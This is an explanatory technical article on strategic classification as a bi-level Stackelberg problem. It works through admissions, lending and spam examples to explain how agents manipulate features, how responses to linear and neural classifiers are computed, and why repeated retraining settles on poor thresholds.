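# Bi-level optimisation in strategic classification

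## What is strategic classification, and why is it a two-level problem?

Strategic classification is the study of how to accept or reject people who know the decision rule and can change the information they present. In bank lending, a common example, applicants who know how a credit score works can open extra credit cards to raise it without becoming any more likely to repay. The field is part of machine learning and takes its main tools from game theory. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gave the problem its name and standard form.

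A small example shows the difficulty. Suppose a college admits applicants on one test score, x, and that scores are spread evenly from 0 to 10. Applicants who start with a score of at least 5 are qualified. Anyone can raise their score at a cost of 1 per unit, say by paying for coaching that teaches only test technique, and everyone values acceptance at 2.

If scores could not move, a threshold at 5 would be perfect. But once the college publishes it, a person at 4 can pay 1 to gain something worth 2, and does. Everyone above 3 gets in, and the college errs on the people between 3 and 5, who make up 20 per cent of the population. Now let the college publish a threshold of 7. The person at 4 would have to pay 3 for a prize worth 2, and stays put. A person at 6 pays 1 and gets in. Everyone above 5 ends up accepted, nobody below 5 does, and the college makes no errors. (Someone at exactly 5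 would only break even, but a single point has no weight in this population.)

If nobody had responded, a threshold of 7 would have been a bad choice, because the college would have turned away every qualified person between 5 and 7. So the college cannot judge a threshold without knowing how people will respond to it, and their response depends on the threshold.

### The problem in symbols

The party that publishes the rule is the learner, and each person subject to it is an agent. A rule $f$ assigns +1 (accept) or -1 (reject) to any set of features. An agent has true features $x$ and a true label $y$, which is +1 for the qualified and -1 for everyone else. The agent may present different features $z$ at a manipulation cost $c(x,z)$, which is zero when $z=x$. The agent's best response is the presentation with the highest value of outcome minus cost:

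$$\Delta_f(x) \in \arg\max_{z}\; f(z) - c(x,z)$$

Going from -1 to +1 raises the first term by 2, which is where the "worth 2" in the example comes from. No rational agent pays more than that. (How agents find the cheapest change is the subject of the next section.)

The learner cares about errors on features as agents present them. Geary and Gouk (2025), in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, call the expected error the strategic risk:

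$$R(f) = \Pr\left[\, f(\Delta_f(x)) \neq y \,\right]$$

In the example, a learner that sets a threshold $t$ between 2 and 10 accepts everyone above $t-2$, so the strategic risk is $|t-7|/10$, which is 0.2 at $t=5$ and 0 at $t=7$.

Put together, the learner's problem is

$$\min_{f}\; \Pr\left[\, f(\Delta_f(x)) \neq y \,\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Delta_f(x) \in \arg\max_{z}\; f(z) - c(x,z) \;\text{ for every } x$$

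In words, the learner chooses the available rule that makes the fewest mistakes about people as they present themselves, given that each person presents whatever is best for them under that rule. The minimisation over rules is the outer problem and the agent's maximisation is the inner one. Geary, Gao and Gouk (2026), in *Non-Linear Strategic Classification Made Practical*, write the problem in this "subject to" form and call the two parts the upper and lower level. Their version averages the loss over a training set, because a real learner has only a sample of the population.

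In strategic classification, $f$ appears in both parts, so changing the rule changes both the decisions and the data. Ordinary classification has no second part. The data are fixed, so changing $f$ changes only the decisions.

### Solving from the last move backwards

Podimata's (2025) survey of the field, *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality*, sets out the order of moves. Nature draws an agent's features. The learner publicly commits to a rule without having seen them. The agent, knowing the rule and their own true features, then chooses what to present.

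Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and in the open, and a follower reacts. It is named after Heinrich von Stackelberg, who in 1934 analysed two firms selling the same good, one of which could anticipate the other's output. Salas (2025) works through the algebra in *Introduction to Bilevel Optimization*. Suppose each firm's profit per unit is 12 minus the two firms' total output. If neither leads, each makes 4 units and earns 16. If one commits first, it makes 6 units and earns 18, while the other's best reply is to make 3 units, which earns it 9. The leader gains because it chooses its output knowing what the reply will be.

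Backward induction solves such a game by working out the last move first. In the admissions example, for any threshold $t$, the agents between $t-2$ and $t$ will move up to $t$ and the rest will stay where they are. Given this behaviour, the learner's error rate is $|t-7|/10$, which depends only on $t$ and is smallest at $t=7$.

The result is a Stackelberg equilibrium, which consists of a rule and the agents' responses to it. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) splits the definition into follower optimality and leader optimality. Follower optimality means that every agent's presentation is the best available to them under the rule. Leader optimality means that no other rule would give the learner a lower strategic risk once agents had responded to that other rule. The paper's formula for leader optimality treats the responses as fixed when the rule changes, but they have to vary, as they do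 in the paper's objective for the leader. With fixed responses, the formula describes a different equilibrium, one that can leave the learner worse off.

### Bi-level programs

A bi-level program is an optimisation problem that has another optimisation problem among its constraints. Bracken and McGill (1973) studied such problems under almost that description, in *Mathematical Programs with Optimization Problems in the Constraints*. In the general form that Salas gives, with the letters changed to avoid a clash, a leader chooses $u$ from a set $U$. A follower sees $u$ and chooses $v$ from a set $K(u)$ so as to minimise an objective $G(u,v)$. The leader's own objective $F$ depends on both choices:

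$$\min_{u \in U}\; F(u,v) \quad \text{subject to} \quad v \in S(u) = \arg\min_{v' \in K(u)} G(u,v')$$

In strategic classification $u$ is the rule, $v$ is everyone's presented features, and $F$ is the learner's expected error.

Somebody else's decision acts as a constraint on the learner's choice. If the learner could choose both $u$ and $v$, it would publish a threshold of 5 and have everybody stay put, with no errors and no costs. The inner problem excludes that combination because the person at 4 would not stay put. It leaves one pattern of responses for each threshold, and the learner has to choose among those pairs. Salas also points out that this need not be thought of as a game. The inner problem can simply be the leader's model of how the follower will react, and then the leader's solution is only as good as that model.

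The definition is incomplete when the follower has several equally good choices. In the optimistic version, the follower picks the one that is best for the leader, and in the pessimistic version, the one that is worst. Hardt and colleagues assume that an agent who would only break even by moving stays put, whereas Shen, Ho-Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Mistake, Manipulation and Margin Guarantees in Online Strategic Classification*, let agents move when they would break even, at a cost of exactly 2. The choice of rule makes no difference in the admissions example, but if a large group of people all scored exactly 5, it would determine whether a threshold of 7 admits the whole group or none of it.

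### How the game differs from its neighbours

Adversarial learning also deals with inputs that someone has altered, but it usually assumes a zero-sum game in which the opponent gains from any error the learner makes. Agents in strategic classification want to be accepted, regardless of whether that is the correct decision. Ehrenberg, Ganz and Rosenfeld (2024) observe in *Adversaries With Incentives* that unqualified users work against the system while qualified users cooperate with it.

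The difference affects which threshold the learner should choose. Suppose that in the admissions example a true adversary could shift any score by up to 2 in either direction. With a threshold of 7, it could cause every qualified person between 5 and 9 to be rejected, for an error rate of 40 per cent. With a threshold of 5, it could push everyone between 3 and 7 across the line, which is also 40 per cent. Every threshold from 3 to 7 gives this same error rate, and no threshold does better. A learner preparing for this adversary would therefore have no reason to prefer 7 to 5. But real qualified applicants don't try to lower their own scores, and with real applicants a threshold of 5 gives 20 per cent errors while a threshold of 7 gives none.

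Training a classifier for the worst case also makes it less accurate when the worst case does not occur. Ehrenberg and colleagues trained an image classifier against a full adversary, and it classified 79.8 per cent of unaltered images correctly, compared with 93.1 per cent for a classifier trained in the ordinary way.

The other related setting is simultaneous play, in which each side chooses without seeing the other's choice. *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems* analyses this case through Nash equilibrium, a pair of actions in which neither player can gain by changing only its own. The admissions example has a bad equilibrium at a threshold of 6. The agents between 4 and 6 all present a score of 6, and half of them are qualified. If the learner treats those presented scores as fixed, accepting the group gives a 10 per cent error rate and so does rejecting it, so no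 other threshold looks better. A learner that moves first can avoid this equilibrium by setting the threshold at 7, because it can anticipate that the unqualified half will then give up.

Every threshold from 6 to 7 is a Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game, so the error-free outcome is only one of those the model allows. Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, warn that a learner should rely on a Nash equilibrium only if it is unique, the opponent can be trusted to play it too, and the opponent knows nothing about the rule beforehand. Publishing the rule violates the last condition. Repeated retraining can settle at the same poor thresholds, so Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, compare only the rule that performs best after deployment to a Stackelberg equilibrium.

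### The standard assumptions

Most of the results in this field rest on four assumptions.

- The rule is public, and agents know it exactly before they choose. Podimata calls this far from the truth in practice. Hardt and colleagues defend it on the grounds that secret rules leak and that regulation sometimes requires openness.
- The learner knows the manipulation cost, and all agents face the same one. If a unit of score really cost 2 in the example, only people above 6 would reach a threshold of 7, and the learner would wrongly reject 10 per cent of the population.
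- Agents are rational. They all want acceptance, they find their best response, and they move only when it pays. *Beyond Rational Illusion* keeps the leader and follower but gives agents a "prospect-based" utility, meant to be closer to how people actually weigh gains and losses.
- True labels do not change. Opening more credit cards does not make anyone a better borrower. Studying harder can make someone a better student, though, and Podimata treats models that allow for real improvement as a separate branch of the field.

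The order of moves is also an assumption. Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, argue that it depends on who adapts faster. If a platform refits its model every few hours and its users adapt once a week, the users do best by anticipating how the platform will respond, which makes them the leaders. Their example is ride-hailing drivers who log off together, wait for the pricing algorithm to raise fares, and log back on. They also prove that when the learner uses logistic regression and agents want a high predicted outcome, both sides prefer the equilibrium in which the agents lead. Most of the literature nonetheless assumes that the learner moves first.

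### Where the model came from

Brückner and Scheffer modelled spam filtering as a game between a leader and a follower. The leader is an email provider that commits to a filter. The follower is a single "data generator" that represents all senders, honest and dishonest, and rewrites messages subject to a penalty that grows with the size of the change. They wrote this as a bi-level program and solved a special case by replacing the inner problem with its optimality conditions. Two versions of their approach beat standard filters on three of the four email collections they tested. The fourth covered only a few months, which was probably too short for senders to have changed much.

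One of their results supports the point about incentives. At the lowest rewriting cost they report, the modelled sender added about 15 words to each spam message and deleted about 18, but changed only about 3 words in each legitimate one. The cost function did not favour legitimate mail, but the sender had little reason to rewrite messages that the filter would let through anyway.

Hardt and colleagues moved the model from spammers to people facing decisions about school, work or credit. They call the learner "Jury" and the agent "Contestant", and each Contestant responds individually, starting from their own features. They don't use a zero-sum model because both sides often want the same thing, such as a good student getting into a good college.

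Brückner and Scheffer define the equilibrium on the training sample, so their optimal filter is the best one for the messages in that sample. Hardt and colleagues instead define it on the population the sample came from, so they must prove that a rule learned from a sample will also do well on new people. Suppose the college has records of a few dozen past applicants, among whom the best unqualified one scored 4.6 and the worst qualified one scored 5.3. Thresholds of 6.6 and 7.2 both make no errors on those records once everyone has responded, but on the whole population, 6.6 misclassifies 4 per cent of people and 7.2 misclassifies 2 per cent.

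## How does an agent choose its manipulation?

An agent's payoff is $f(z) - c(x,z)$, and because $f$ takes only two values there is not much to compare. Someone whose true features already pass gets 1 by staying put, and no move can beat that. Someone whose true features fail gets -1 by staying. Moving to another failing point still brings -1 and adds a cost. Moving to a passing point $z$ brings $1 - c(x,z)$, so the best passing point is the cheapest one, and it beats staying only if $1 - c(x,z) > -1$, which means it must cost less than 2. Hardt and colleagues state the result in this form:

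$$\Delta_f(x) = \begin{cases} x & \text{if } f(x) = 1 \\ z^\star & \text{if } f(x) = -1 \text{ and } c(x,z^\star) < 2 \\ x & \text{if } f(x) = -1 \text{ and } c(x,z^\star) \ge 2 \end{cases} \qquad z^\star \in \arg\min_{z:\, f(z)=1} c(x,z)$$

So the agent finds the accepted point with the lowest cost and checks whether acceptance is worth that cost. This requires a lowest-cost accepted point to exist. If a college admitted only scores strictly above 7, there would be no such point, because 7.01 has a lower cost than 7.1, and 7.001 has a lower cost still. Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021), in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, avoid this problem by assuming that the accepted region includes its boundary. In papers that label people 0 and 1, acceptance has a separate value, and setting that value to 2 makes the agent behave the same way.

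### Linear rules

A linear rule accepts $z$ when the score $h(z) = w \cdot z + b$ is at least zero. Suppose that the cost of a move is half the squared distance, $c(x,z) = \tfrac{1}{2}\|z-x\|^2$. The cheapest accepted point is then the nearest one, which lies straight across the boundary. Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld (2025), in *Strategic Classification with Non-Linear Classifiers*, give the formula for this projection. In the notation used here it is

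$$z^\star = x - \frac{h(x)}{\|w\|^2}\, w$$

With $w = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $b = -5$, an agent at $x = (3, 2)$ has a score of $1.8 + 1.6 - 5 = -1.6$, so the rule rejects them. Since $w$ has length 1, the boundary is 1.6 away, and the nearest point on it is $(3,2) + 1.6 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (3.96, 3.28)$. The cost of moving there is $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 1.6^2 = 1.28$. This is less than the gain of 2 from being accepted, so the agent moves and ends up with $1 - 1.28 = -0.28$ instead of $-1$.

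With this cost, an agent will move any distance less than 2, since $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 2^2 = 2$. The agents who move therefore come from a band of width 2 on the rejected side of the boundary, and they all move in the direction of $w$. Doubling $w$ and $b$ would double everyone's score without changing whom the rule accepts or what anyone does.

Under a different cost, agents move in a different direction. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues, 2026) gives each feature its own cost per unit of increase and lets agents lower a feature for free. An agent who moves then changes only the feature that adds most to the score per unit of cost. If both features in the example cost 1 per unit, the agent would raise the second, because each unit of it adds 0.8 to the score and a unit of the first adds 0.6. The agent needs to raise their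 score by 1.6, so they would increase the second feature by 2 and present $(3, 4)$. This costs 2, which is exactly the value of acceptance.

### Where the response jumps

As a rule changes gradually, each agent's response mostly changes gradually too, but there are two kinds of jump.

An agent's presented score can change abruptly when the agent gives up manipulating it. In the admissions example, where each point of score costs 1, a person who starts at 4 presents exactly the threshold score as the college raises its threshold from 4 towards 6. When the threshold reaches 6, manipulation is no longer worth the cost, so the presented score drops back to 4 and the college's decision changes from acceptance to rejection.

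Across a population this leaves a visible mark. With a threshold of 7, a fifth of all applicants present a score of exactly 7 and nobody presents anything between 5 and 7. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that any response by such agents, unless nobody moves at all, produces a discontinuity of this kind, whatever the cost function, provided that it is continuous and grows with distance. They trace it to the all-or-nothing decision: an applicant who narrowly misses gets no more than one who misses by a mile. (They also point out that real credit scores show no such break at a common lending cutoff, which is a problem for the model of the agent.)

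The other jump happens when the cheapest way to meet the rule changes. Suppose two features each cost 1 per unit to raise, an agent has 3 of each, and the rule requires a weighted average of 3.5. With weights of 0.51 and 0.49, the agent raises the first feature by 0.98 and presents $(3.98, 3)$. If the weights change slightly, to 0.49 and 0.51, the agent raises the second feature instead and presents $(3, 3.98)$, which is far from the first response.

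As long as true labels are fixed, this second kind of jump does not affect the learner's error rate, because the learner accepts the agent either way. In the model that Shrivastava and colleagues study, however, changing a feature can make someone better qualified. One feature may improve a person's real ability more than the other, so their error measure can jump when agents switch between the two.

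### Ties

The agent who can reach $(3,4)$ at a cost of exactly 2 is indifferent between moving and staying. Shrivastava and colleagues have the agent move, and the rule accepts it. Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld use the same convention. *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (2026) has the agent move only if the cost is strictly below the gain, so here the agent stays, as in Hardt and colleagues' model. The agent also stays in *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024), which breaks ties in favour of the lowest-cost option, because staying has zero cost.

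The convention that indifferent agents stay is neither optimistic nor pessimistic in the bi-level sense, because whether it helps the college depends on the threshold. At a threshold of 7, the people at exactly 5 are indifferent and qualified, so the college wants them to move. At a threshold of 6, the people at exactly 4 are indifferent and unqualified, so the college wants them to stay.

Ties can also arise between two accepted points that are equally cheap. Hardt and colleagues allow the agent to pick either. Brückner and Scheffer have the learner prepare for the worst, so their learner minimises its loss under whichever of the follower's equally good responses hurts it most:

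$$\min_{w}\; \max_{v \in S(w)}\; F(w, v)$$

Here $S(w)$ is the set of best responses to the rule $w$, and $F$ is the learner's loss. The extra maximisation generally makes the problem harder. *A Review of Bilevel Optimization* (2025) describes the pessimistic version as effectively a three-level task, because the learner has to keep track of which best response is the most damaging. Brückner and Scheffer avoid this difficulty in the case they solve. Their follower's objective includes a penalty that grows with the square of the change, and the rest of the objective is convex, so the follower has only one best response in the space where the filter operates. The maximisation then has only one option, so the middle level disappears.

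Tie-breaking can greatly affect how many mistakes a learner makes when it sees only the features people present. Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, study agents who can each move for free to a fixed set of alternatives. The usual assumption is that an agent with no winning alternative stays put, so the learner knows that anyone it rejects has presented their true features. If such agents may move to a losing alternative instead, the rejected features could have come from any feature vector that can reach them. Let $k_{\text{in}}$ be the largest number of such origins for any presented feature vector. Shao and colleagues prove that dropping the assumption can multiply a deterministic learner's worst-case number of mistakes by about $k_{\text{in}}$. This tie cannot arise in the cost model if every move has a positive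 cost, because moving to a losing alternative is then strictly worse than staying put.

### Agents who maximise the score

Not every paper gives its agents a yes-or-no payoff. Dong, Roth and colleagues (2017), in *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences*, have agents maximise the raw score minus the cost, $h(z) - c(x,z)$. For the agent at $(3,2)$ the problem becomes

$$\max_z\; w \cdot z + b - \tfrac{1}{2}\|z - x\|^2$$

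Setting the derivative to zero gives $w - (z - x) = 0$, so $z = x + w = (3.6, 2.8)$. The agent moves by $w$, at a manipulation cost of 0.5. Their score rises from -1.6 to -0.6, and the rule still rejects them. By the yes-or-no measure they end up with -1.5, which is worse than if they had not moved. Every other agent also moves by $w$, including those the rule would have accepted anyway.

The size of the move now depends on the scale of the score. Doubling $w$ and $b$ leaves every decision unchanged, but the same agent moves twice as far, to $(4.2, 3.6)$, which is well past the boundary, at a cost of 2. A learner that modelled its applicants this way could seem to halve manipulation just by halving $w$ and $b$, although an applicant who cares only about getting in would behave exactly as before.

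Both kinds of agent appear throughout the literature, often under the same name, "best response". Hardt and colleagues, Jagadeesan and colleagues, Shrivastava and colleagues, and Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld all use the yes-or-no payoff. Levanon and Rosenfeld (2021) also use it in *Strategic Classification Made Practical*, but they replace the step from -1 to +1 with a smooth S-shaped curve when they compute responses. A temperature setting controls how closely the curve follows the step.

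In some models, agents respond to the raw score. Dong and colleagues let only the truly negative agents respond, so spammers rewrite their messages but honest senders don't. Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt simulated loan applicants who want a low predicted risk of default and pay $\|z-x\|^2/2\varepsilon$ to change their features. Every applicant shifts their changeable features by $\varepsilon$ times the model's weights on those features, regardless of their starting values. Brückner and Scheffer's data generator also responds to the score, but through a loss function that can be nonlinear, so it may alter some messages more than others.

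The raw-score payoff is easier to work with because the agent's response varies smoothly with the rule and ties between best responses don't matter. Dong and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on the cost, all of an agent's best responses have the same score. Those conditions exclude a cost equal to plain distance. With that cost and weights of length 2, each unit of distance would add 2 to the score and 1 to the cost, so the agent would never stop moving. With weights of length one half, no agent would move.

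The right payoff depends on the application. If a bank sets interest rates by score, every borrower benefits from a slightly better score. If it only approves or rejects loans, a borrower gains nothing from a better score that still fails, so a theorem about agents who value the raw score may not apply to the bank's customers.

### Non-linear rules

When the boundary is curved, agents at different points move in different directions, and there is usually no formula for the accepted point that takes the least effort to reach. If the rule rejects everyone inside a circle and accepts everyone outside it, an agent at the centre has infinitely many equally easy ways out. A neural network requires a numerical search for the agent's response.

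The obvious search method is gradient ascent, which repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that improves the payoff fastest. It fails on the yes-or-no payoff because $f$ is flat almost everywhere, so its slope gives no clue to where the boundary is. The gradient response gets round this by replacing $f$ with the score $h$:

$$\Delta^{GD}(x) = \arg\max_z\; h(z) - c(x,z)$$

This raw-score response is exact in the simulation by Hardt, Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and Zrnic, because their applicants care about the score. For a yes-or-no agent it is only an approximation, and Geary, Gao and Gouk (2025) explain what goes wrong in *Computing Strategic Responses to Non-Linear Classifiers*. A yes-or-no agent never accepts a manipulation cost above 2, but the score has no ceiling, so a raw-score agent has no such limit. Some agents go further past the boundary than they need to, and others stop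 short of it when they could have been accepted.

Their alternative, the Lagrangian dual response, starts from the cheapest accepted point and writes the agent's problem with explicit constraints:

$$\min_z\; c(x,z) \quad \text{subject to} \quad h(z) \ge \epsilon \;\text{ and }\; c(x,z) \le 2$$

The small positive number $\epsilon$ makes sure that the agent lands on the accepted side. A Lagrangian turns constraints into penalties by giving each one a multiplier, which acts as a price for violating it. Violating the first constraint means that $\epsilon - h(z)$ is positive, and violating the second means that $c(x,z) - 2$ is positive. Adding a price times each violation gives

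$$L(z, \mu_1, \mu_2) = c(x,z) - \mu_1\big(h(z) - \epsilon\big) + \mu_2\big(c(x,z) - 2\big), \qquad \mu_1, \mu_2 \ge 0$$

The agent minimises $L$ over $z$ while the multipliers adjust to maximise it. The minus sign in front of $\mu_1$ is essential. Geary and colleagues print it correctly in their 2025 paper, but their longer 2026 paper has a plus sign. With a plus sign, the maximising multiplier for a rejected agent would be zero, so the agent would face no penalty and would always minimise $L$ by staying at $x$.

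The computation alternates between two steps:

- Move $z$ a little way downhill on $L$, which trades the cost of moving against the current price of being rejected.
- Raise $\mu_1$ if the score is still below $\epsilon$ and lower it if the score is above. Do the same for $\mu_2$ according to whether the cost is above or below 2. Reset any negative price to zero.

In the linear example, with $\epsilon$ close to zero, the process settles where $z = x + \mu_1 w$ and the score is zero. This requires $\mu_1 = 1.6$, which gives the exact best response, $(3.96, 3.28)$. The gradient response is equivalent to fixing $\mu_1$ at 1 for every agent and ignoring $\mu_2$, whereas the Lagrangian method finds the right value of $\mu_1$ for each agent.

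If an agent is too far from the boundary to be accepted at a cost below 2, no point satisfies both constraints. Geary and colleagues therefore add a final check to both methods. If the resulting point is not accepted, or costs 2 or more, they discard it and leave the agent at $x$. With the gradient response, this check leaves many agents at $x$ who would in fact game the classifier. The agent 1.6 from the boundary moves by the length of $w$, so they pass the check only if that length is between 1.6 and 2. If the length is 1, the method records them as staying put, although their best response is to move.

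Geary and colleagues say that their method is guaranteed to find the best response if, for example, $h$ and $c$ are both convex in $z$. The cost should be convex, but the score should be concave. The points with $h(z) \ge \epsilon$ then form a convex set, and a convex cost has no inferior local optima over a convex set. A convex score can create one, as with the single-feature score $h(z) = z^2 - 1$, which accepts everything at or above 1 and at or below -1. The nearest accepted point to an agent at 0.2 is 1, but -1 is also a local optimum, and a search that moves left can end there. The error doesn't affect linear scores, which are both convex and concave, but it matters for one of the model types in the 2025 experiments, a neural network constrained to be convex in its inputs. Ordinary neural networks are neither convex nor concave, so the method guarantees only a local optimum for them.

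### Measuring how close an approximation comes

Geary and colleagues compared both methods with the exact formula in a two-dimensional test with a linear rule. (Their printed formula has $\|w\|$ where it should have $\|w\|^2$, which makes no difference if the weights have length 1.) The Lagrangian response reproduced the true behaviour, but the gradient response made both of the errors described above.

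For a neural network there is no exact answer to compare with, so their 2026 paper introduces a measure called agreement. Say that a response "games" a point if it changes the rule's decision about that point. Let $I(\Delta)$ be the set of points that a response $\Delta$ games, and let $\Delta^*$ be the true best response. Agreement is the overlap between the two sets divided by their union:

$$A(\Delta, \Delta^*) = \frac{|I(\Delta) \cap I(\Delta^*)|}{|I(\Delta) \cup I(\Delta^*)|}$$

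This still involves the unknown $\Delta^*$. But suppose $\Delta$ is "reputable", the paper's term for never gaming a point that the true best response would leave alone. Then $I(\Delta)$ lies inside $I(\Delta^*)$, so their overlap is $I(\Delta)$ and their union is $I(\Delta^*)$. Agreement is therefore the number of points that $\Delta$ games divided by the number that $\Delta^*$ games. The denominator is unknown but is the same for every method, so whichever reputable method games more points has the higher agreement.

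The final check makes any method reputable, because a point passes only if the agent has found an accepted position at a manipulation cost below 2, and a perfectly rational agent would then have moved as well. Without the check, a method could game more people and still agree less with the true response. Suppose the true response games 40 people. A method that games 30, 20 of them wrongly, has an agreement of 10/60, or 0.17, while a reputable method that games only 20 has an agreement of 20/40, or 0.5.

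Agreement doesn't measure where agents end up or their manipulation costs, so a method that moves every successful agent far past the boundary can still score a perfect 1.

The 2026 paper uses this reasoning to compare the two methods on nine datasets. On each dataset, Geary and colleagues trained a linear model and a neural network with two hidden layers without accounting for manipulation, then measured the percentage of points that each method gamed.

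| Dataset | Linear, gradient | Linear, Lagrangian | Network, gradient | Network, Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Customer Churn | 3.05 | 24.45 | 0.40 | 12.80 |
| Default of credit card clients | 1.27 | 6.02 | 1.67 | 4.70 |
| Employee | 0.00 | 0.32 | 17.29 | 15.57 |
| Give Me Some Credit | 3.83 | 24.92 | 4.97 | 20.85 |
| Houses | 1.45 | 10.76 | 1.31 | 9.54 |
| HR Analytics | 3.76 | 8.77 | 4.38 | 13.26 |
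| Mobile c36 | 34.98 | 37.64 | 0.00 | 28.75 |
| Statlog | 1.50 | 32.00 | 1.50 | 25.50 |
| Water Quality | 0.00 | 16.76 | 0.73 | 12.75 |

The Lagrangian response gamed more points than the gradient response in 17 of the 18 comparisons. The exception was the neural network on the Employee data, where the gradient response gamed 17.29 per cent of points and the Lagrangian response 15.57 per cent, with overlapping 95 per cent intervals. Since both methods are reputable, they can also be combined by counting a point as gamed if either method games it. Geary and colleagues do this when they need the best available estimate of the true response.

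These figures rank the two methods but do not show how close either comes to the true figure. For the linear models, the closed form could have given that figure, but the comparison omits it. It may have been higher, because Geary and colleagues scaled the cost on each dataset so that about half of the points could game a linear model. If that scaling worked as intended, the Lagrangian response also missed many points that could have gamed the model, since at most 38 per cent did so under it, and almost none did on the Employee data.

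The size of the gap also depends heavily on the set-up. In the 2025 experiments on Give Me Some Credit, a dataset about borrowers in financial distress, gaming against an ordinarily trained linear model succeeded on 48.72 per cent of points with the Lagrangian response and 42.59 per cent with the gradient response. In the 2026 experiments, with the same dataset and type of model, the figures were 24.92 and 3.83 per cent.

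## How does anticipating agents differ from retraining after they have moved?

When the people a model scores start to behave differently, the usual remedy is to retrain it on recent data. For example, a lender whose applicants have learned to game its credit score retrains on its latest applications. It doesn't need to know how hard the score is to manipulate or what applicants' true features are. But retraining assumes that applicants won't change their behaviour again, whereas the leader in a Stackelberg game chooses its rule by anticipating how they will respond to it.

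### Two parts of one derivative

Suppose a rule scores a single feature $z$ as $bz$, and an unqualified agent cares about the raw score. The agent maximises $bz - \tfrac{1}{2}(z-x)^2$, so they present $z = x + b$ and receive a score of $bx + b^2$. The learner wants an unqualified agent's score to be low, so the learner's loss here is the score itself.

At $b=1$ and $x=0.5$, the agent presents 1.5. If the agent stayed there while the learner raised $b$, the loss would rise at a rate of 1.5, which is the direct derivative. But the agent also moves up by one unit for every unit increase in $b$, and each unit of movement adds $b = 1$ to the score, so the indirect derivative is 1. The total is 2.5, which matches the derivative of $bx + b^2$, $x + 2b$.

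Geary and colleagues write the split for a general loss $\ell$, rule parameters $\theta$ and response $\Delta$:

$$\frac{d\ell}{d\theta} = \underbrace{\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \theta}}_{\text{direct}} + \underbrace{\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \Delta}\,\frac{\partial \Delta}{\partial \theta}}_{\text{indirect}}$$

Retraining uses only the direct part because it treats the presented features as fixed data. Here it would underestimate the effect of the weight by 40 per cent. The indirect part is harder to compute because the learner has to differentiate through the agent's optimisation.

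### Retraining the admissions rule

In the admissions example, people whose scores start at 5 or above are qualified, and anyone will raise their score by up to 2 points to get in. Suppose the college starts with a threshold of 5 and each year picks the threshold that would have made the fewest errors on the scores it has just seen. Thresholds are multiples of 0.01, so that there is a smallest threshold above 5. If several thresholds tie, the college keeps the one it has.

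In the first year, everyone between 3 and 5 presents exactly 5. They are all unqualified, so a threshold of 5.01 looks nearly perfect on these records. It would reject all of them and wrongly reject only the qualified people between 5 and 5.01, for an error rate of 0.1 per cent. But when the college adopts it, the unqualified group moves to 5.01, and the true error rate is 19.9 per cent. The college then raises the threshold again, and the group moves to the new threshold.

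Each time the college raises the threshold, it also brings more qualified people into the pile. At a threshold $t$ between 5 and 7, the pile holds everyone from $t-2$ to $t$. Its unqualified members make up $(7-t)/10$ of the population, and its qualified members make up $(t-5)/10$. The college keeps raising the threshold as long as rejecting the pile looks better than accepting it.

| Current threshold | Error if the college keeps it (%) | Apparent error one step higher (%) |
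|---|---|---|
| 5.00 | 20.0 | 0.1 |
| 5.50 | 15.0 | 5.1 |
| 5.99 | 10.1 | 10.0 |
| 6.00 | 10.0 | 10.1 |
| 6.50 | 5.0 | 15.1 |
| 7.00 | 0.0 | 20.1 |

After 100 rounds the process stops at a threshold of 6, with an error rate of 10 per cent, although a threshold of 7 would give no errors. Raising the threshold from 6 to 6.01 would lower the error rate slightly, because the qualified people in the pile would move up to meet it and the unqualified people who started between 4 and 4.01 would give up. The records don't include these responses, so judged by the records, a threshold of 6.01 would reject everyone in the pile.

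Every threshold $t$ from 6 to 7 is stable for the same reason. Raising it appears to produce an error of at least $(t-5)/10$, which is at least as large as the current error of $(7-t)/10$ when $t$ is 6 or more. Lowering it to a value above $t-2$ changes nothing, because nobody presents a score between $t-2$ and $t$. Lowering it further admits more unqualified people.

The best threshold is at the edge of this range. If the college overshoots to 7.01, its true error rate is only 0.1 per cent. But the people between 5 and 5.01 no longer move, and a threshold of 5 makes no errors on the records. Retraining so returns the college to a threshold of 5 and an error rate of 20 per cent, and the threshold starts climbing to 6 again.

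Stability also depends on how the college breaks ties. When the threshold is 6, every threshold from 4 to 6 fits the records equally well. A college that chose the middle of that range would return to 5 and keep cycling through the same thresholds.

Even a small share of applicants who never manipulate can remove the stable thresholds altogether. Suppose one applicant in ten, regardless of score, never manipulates. These people fill the gap below the threshold, so the college can see that it is rejecting qualified people there. With retraining, the threshold now climbs from 5 to 5.95, falls back to 5 and repeats, while the true error rate swings between about 10 and 18 per cent. A fixed threshold of 7 would keep the error rate at 2 per cent. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove a general version for thresholds on one feature, where the chance of being qualified rises with the feature. If some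 but not all of the population never manipulates, no threshold is even locally stable. In their simulation of 100,000 people, retraining made the threshold swing widely even when that share was close to zero.

### Stable rules and optimal rules

Strategic classification is one case of a wider problem, in which a prediction changes the data it is meant to predict. Economists have studied this problem for decades, but, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note, machine learning theory until recently assumed that data do not react to the model. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gave the problem a general form.

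Let a record $s$ be one person's presented features together with their true label, and let $D(\theta)$ be the distribution of records once people have responded to the rule $\theta$. The expected loss of a rule $\varphi$ on people who have responded to $\theta$ is

$$R(\theta, \varphi) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim D(\theta)}\, \ell(s; \varphi)$$

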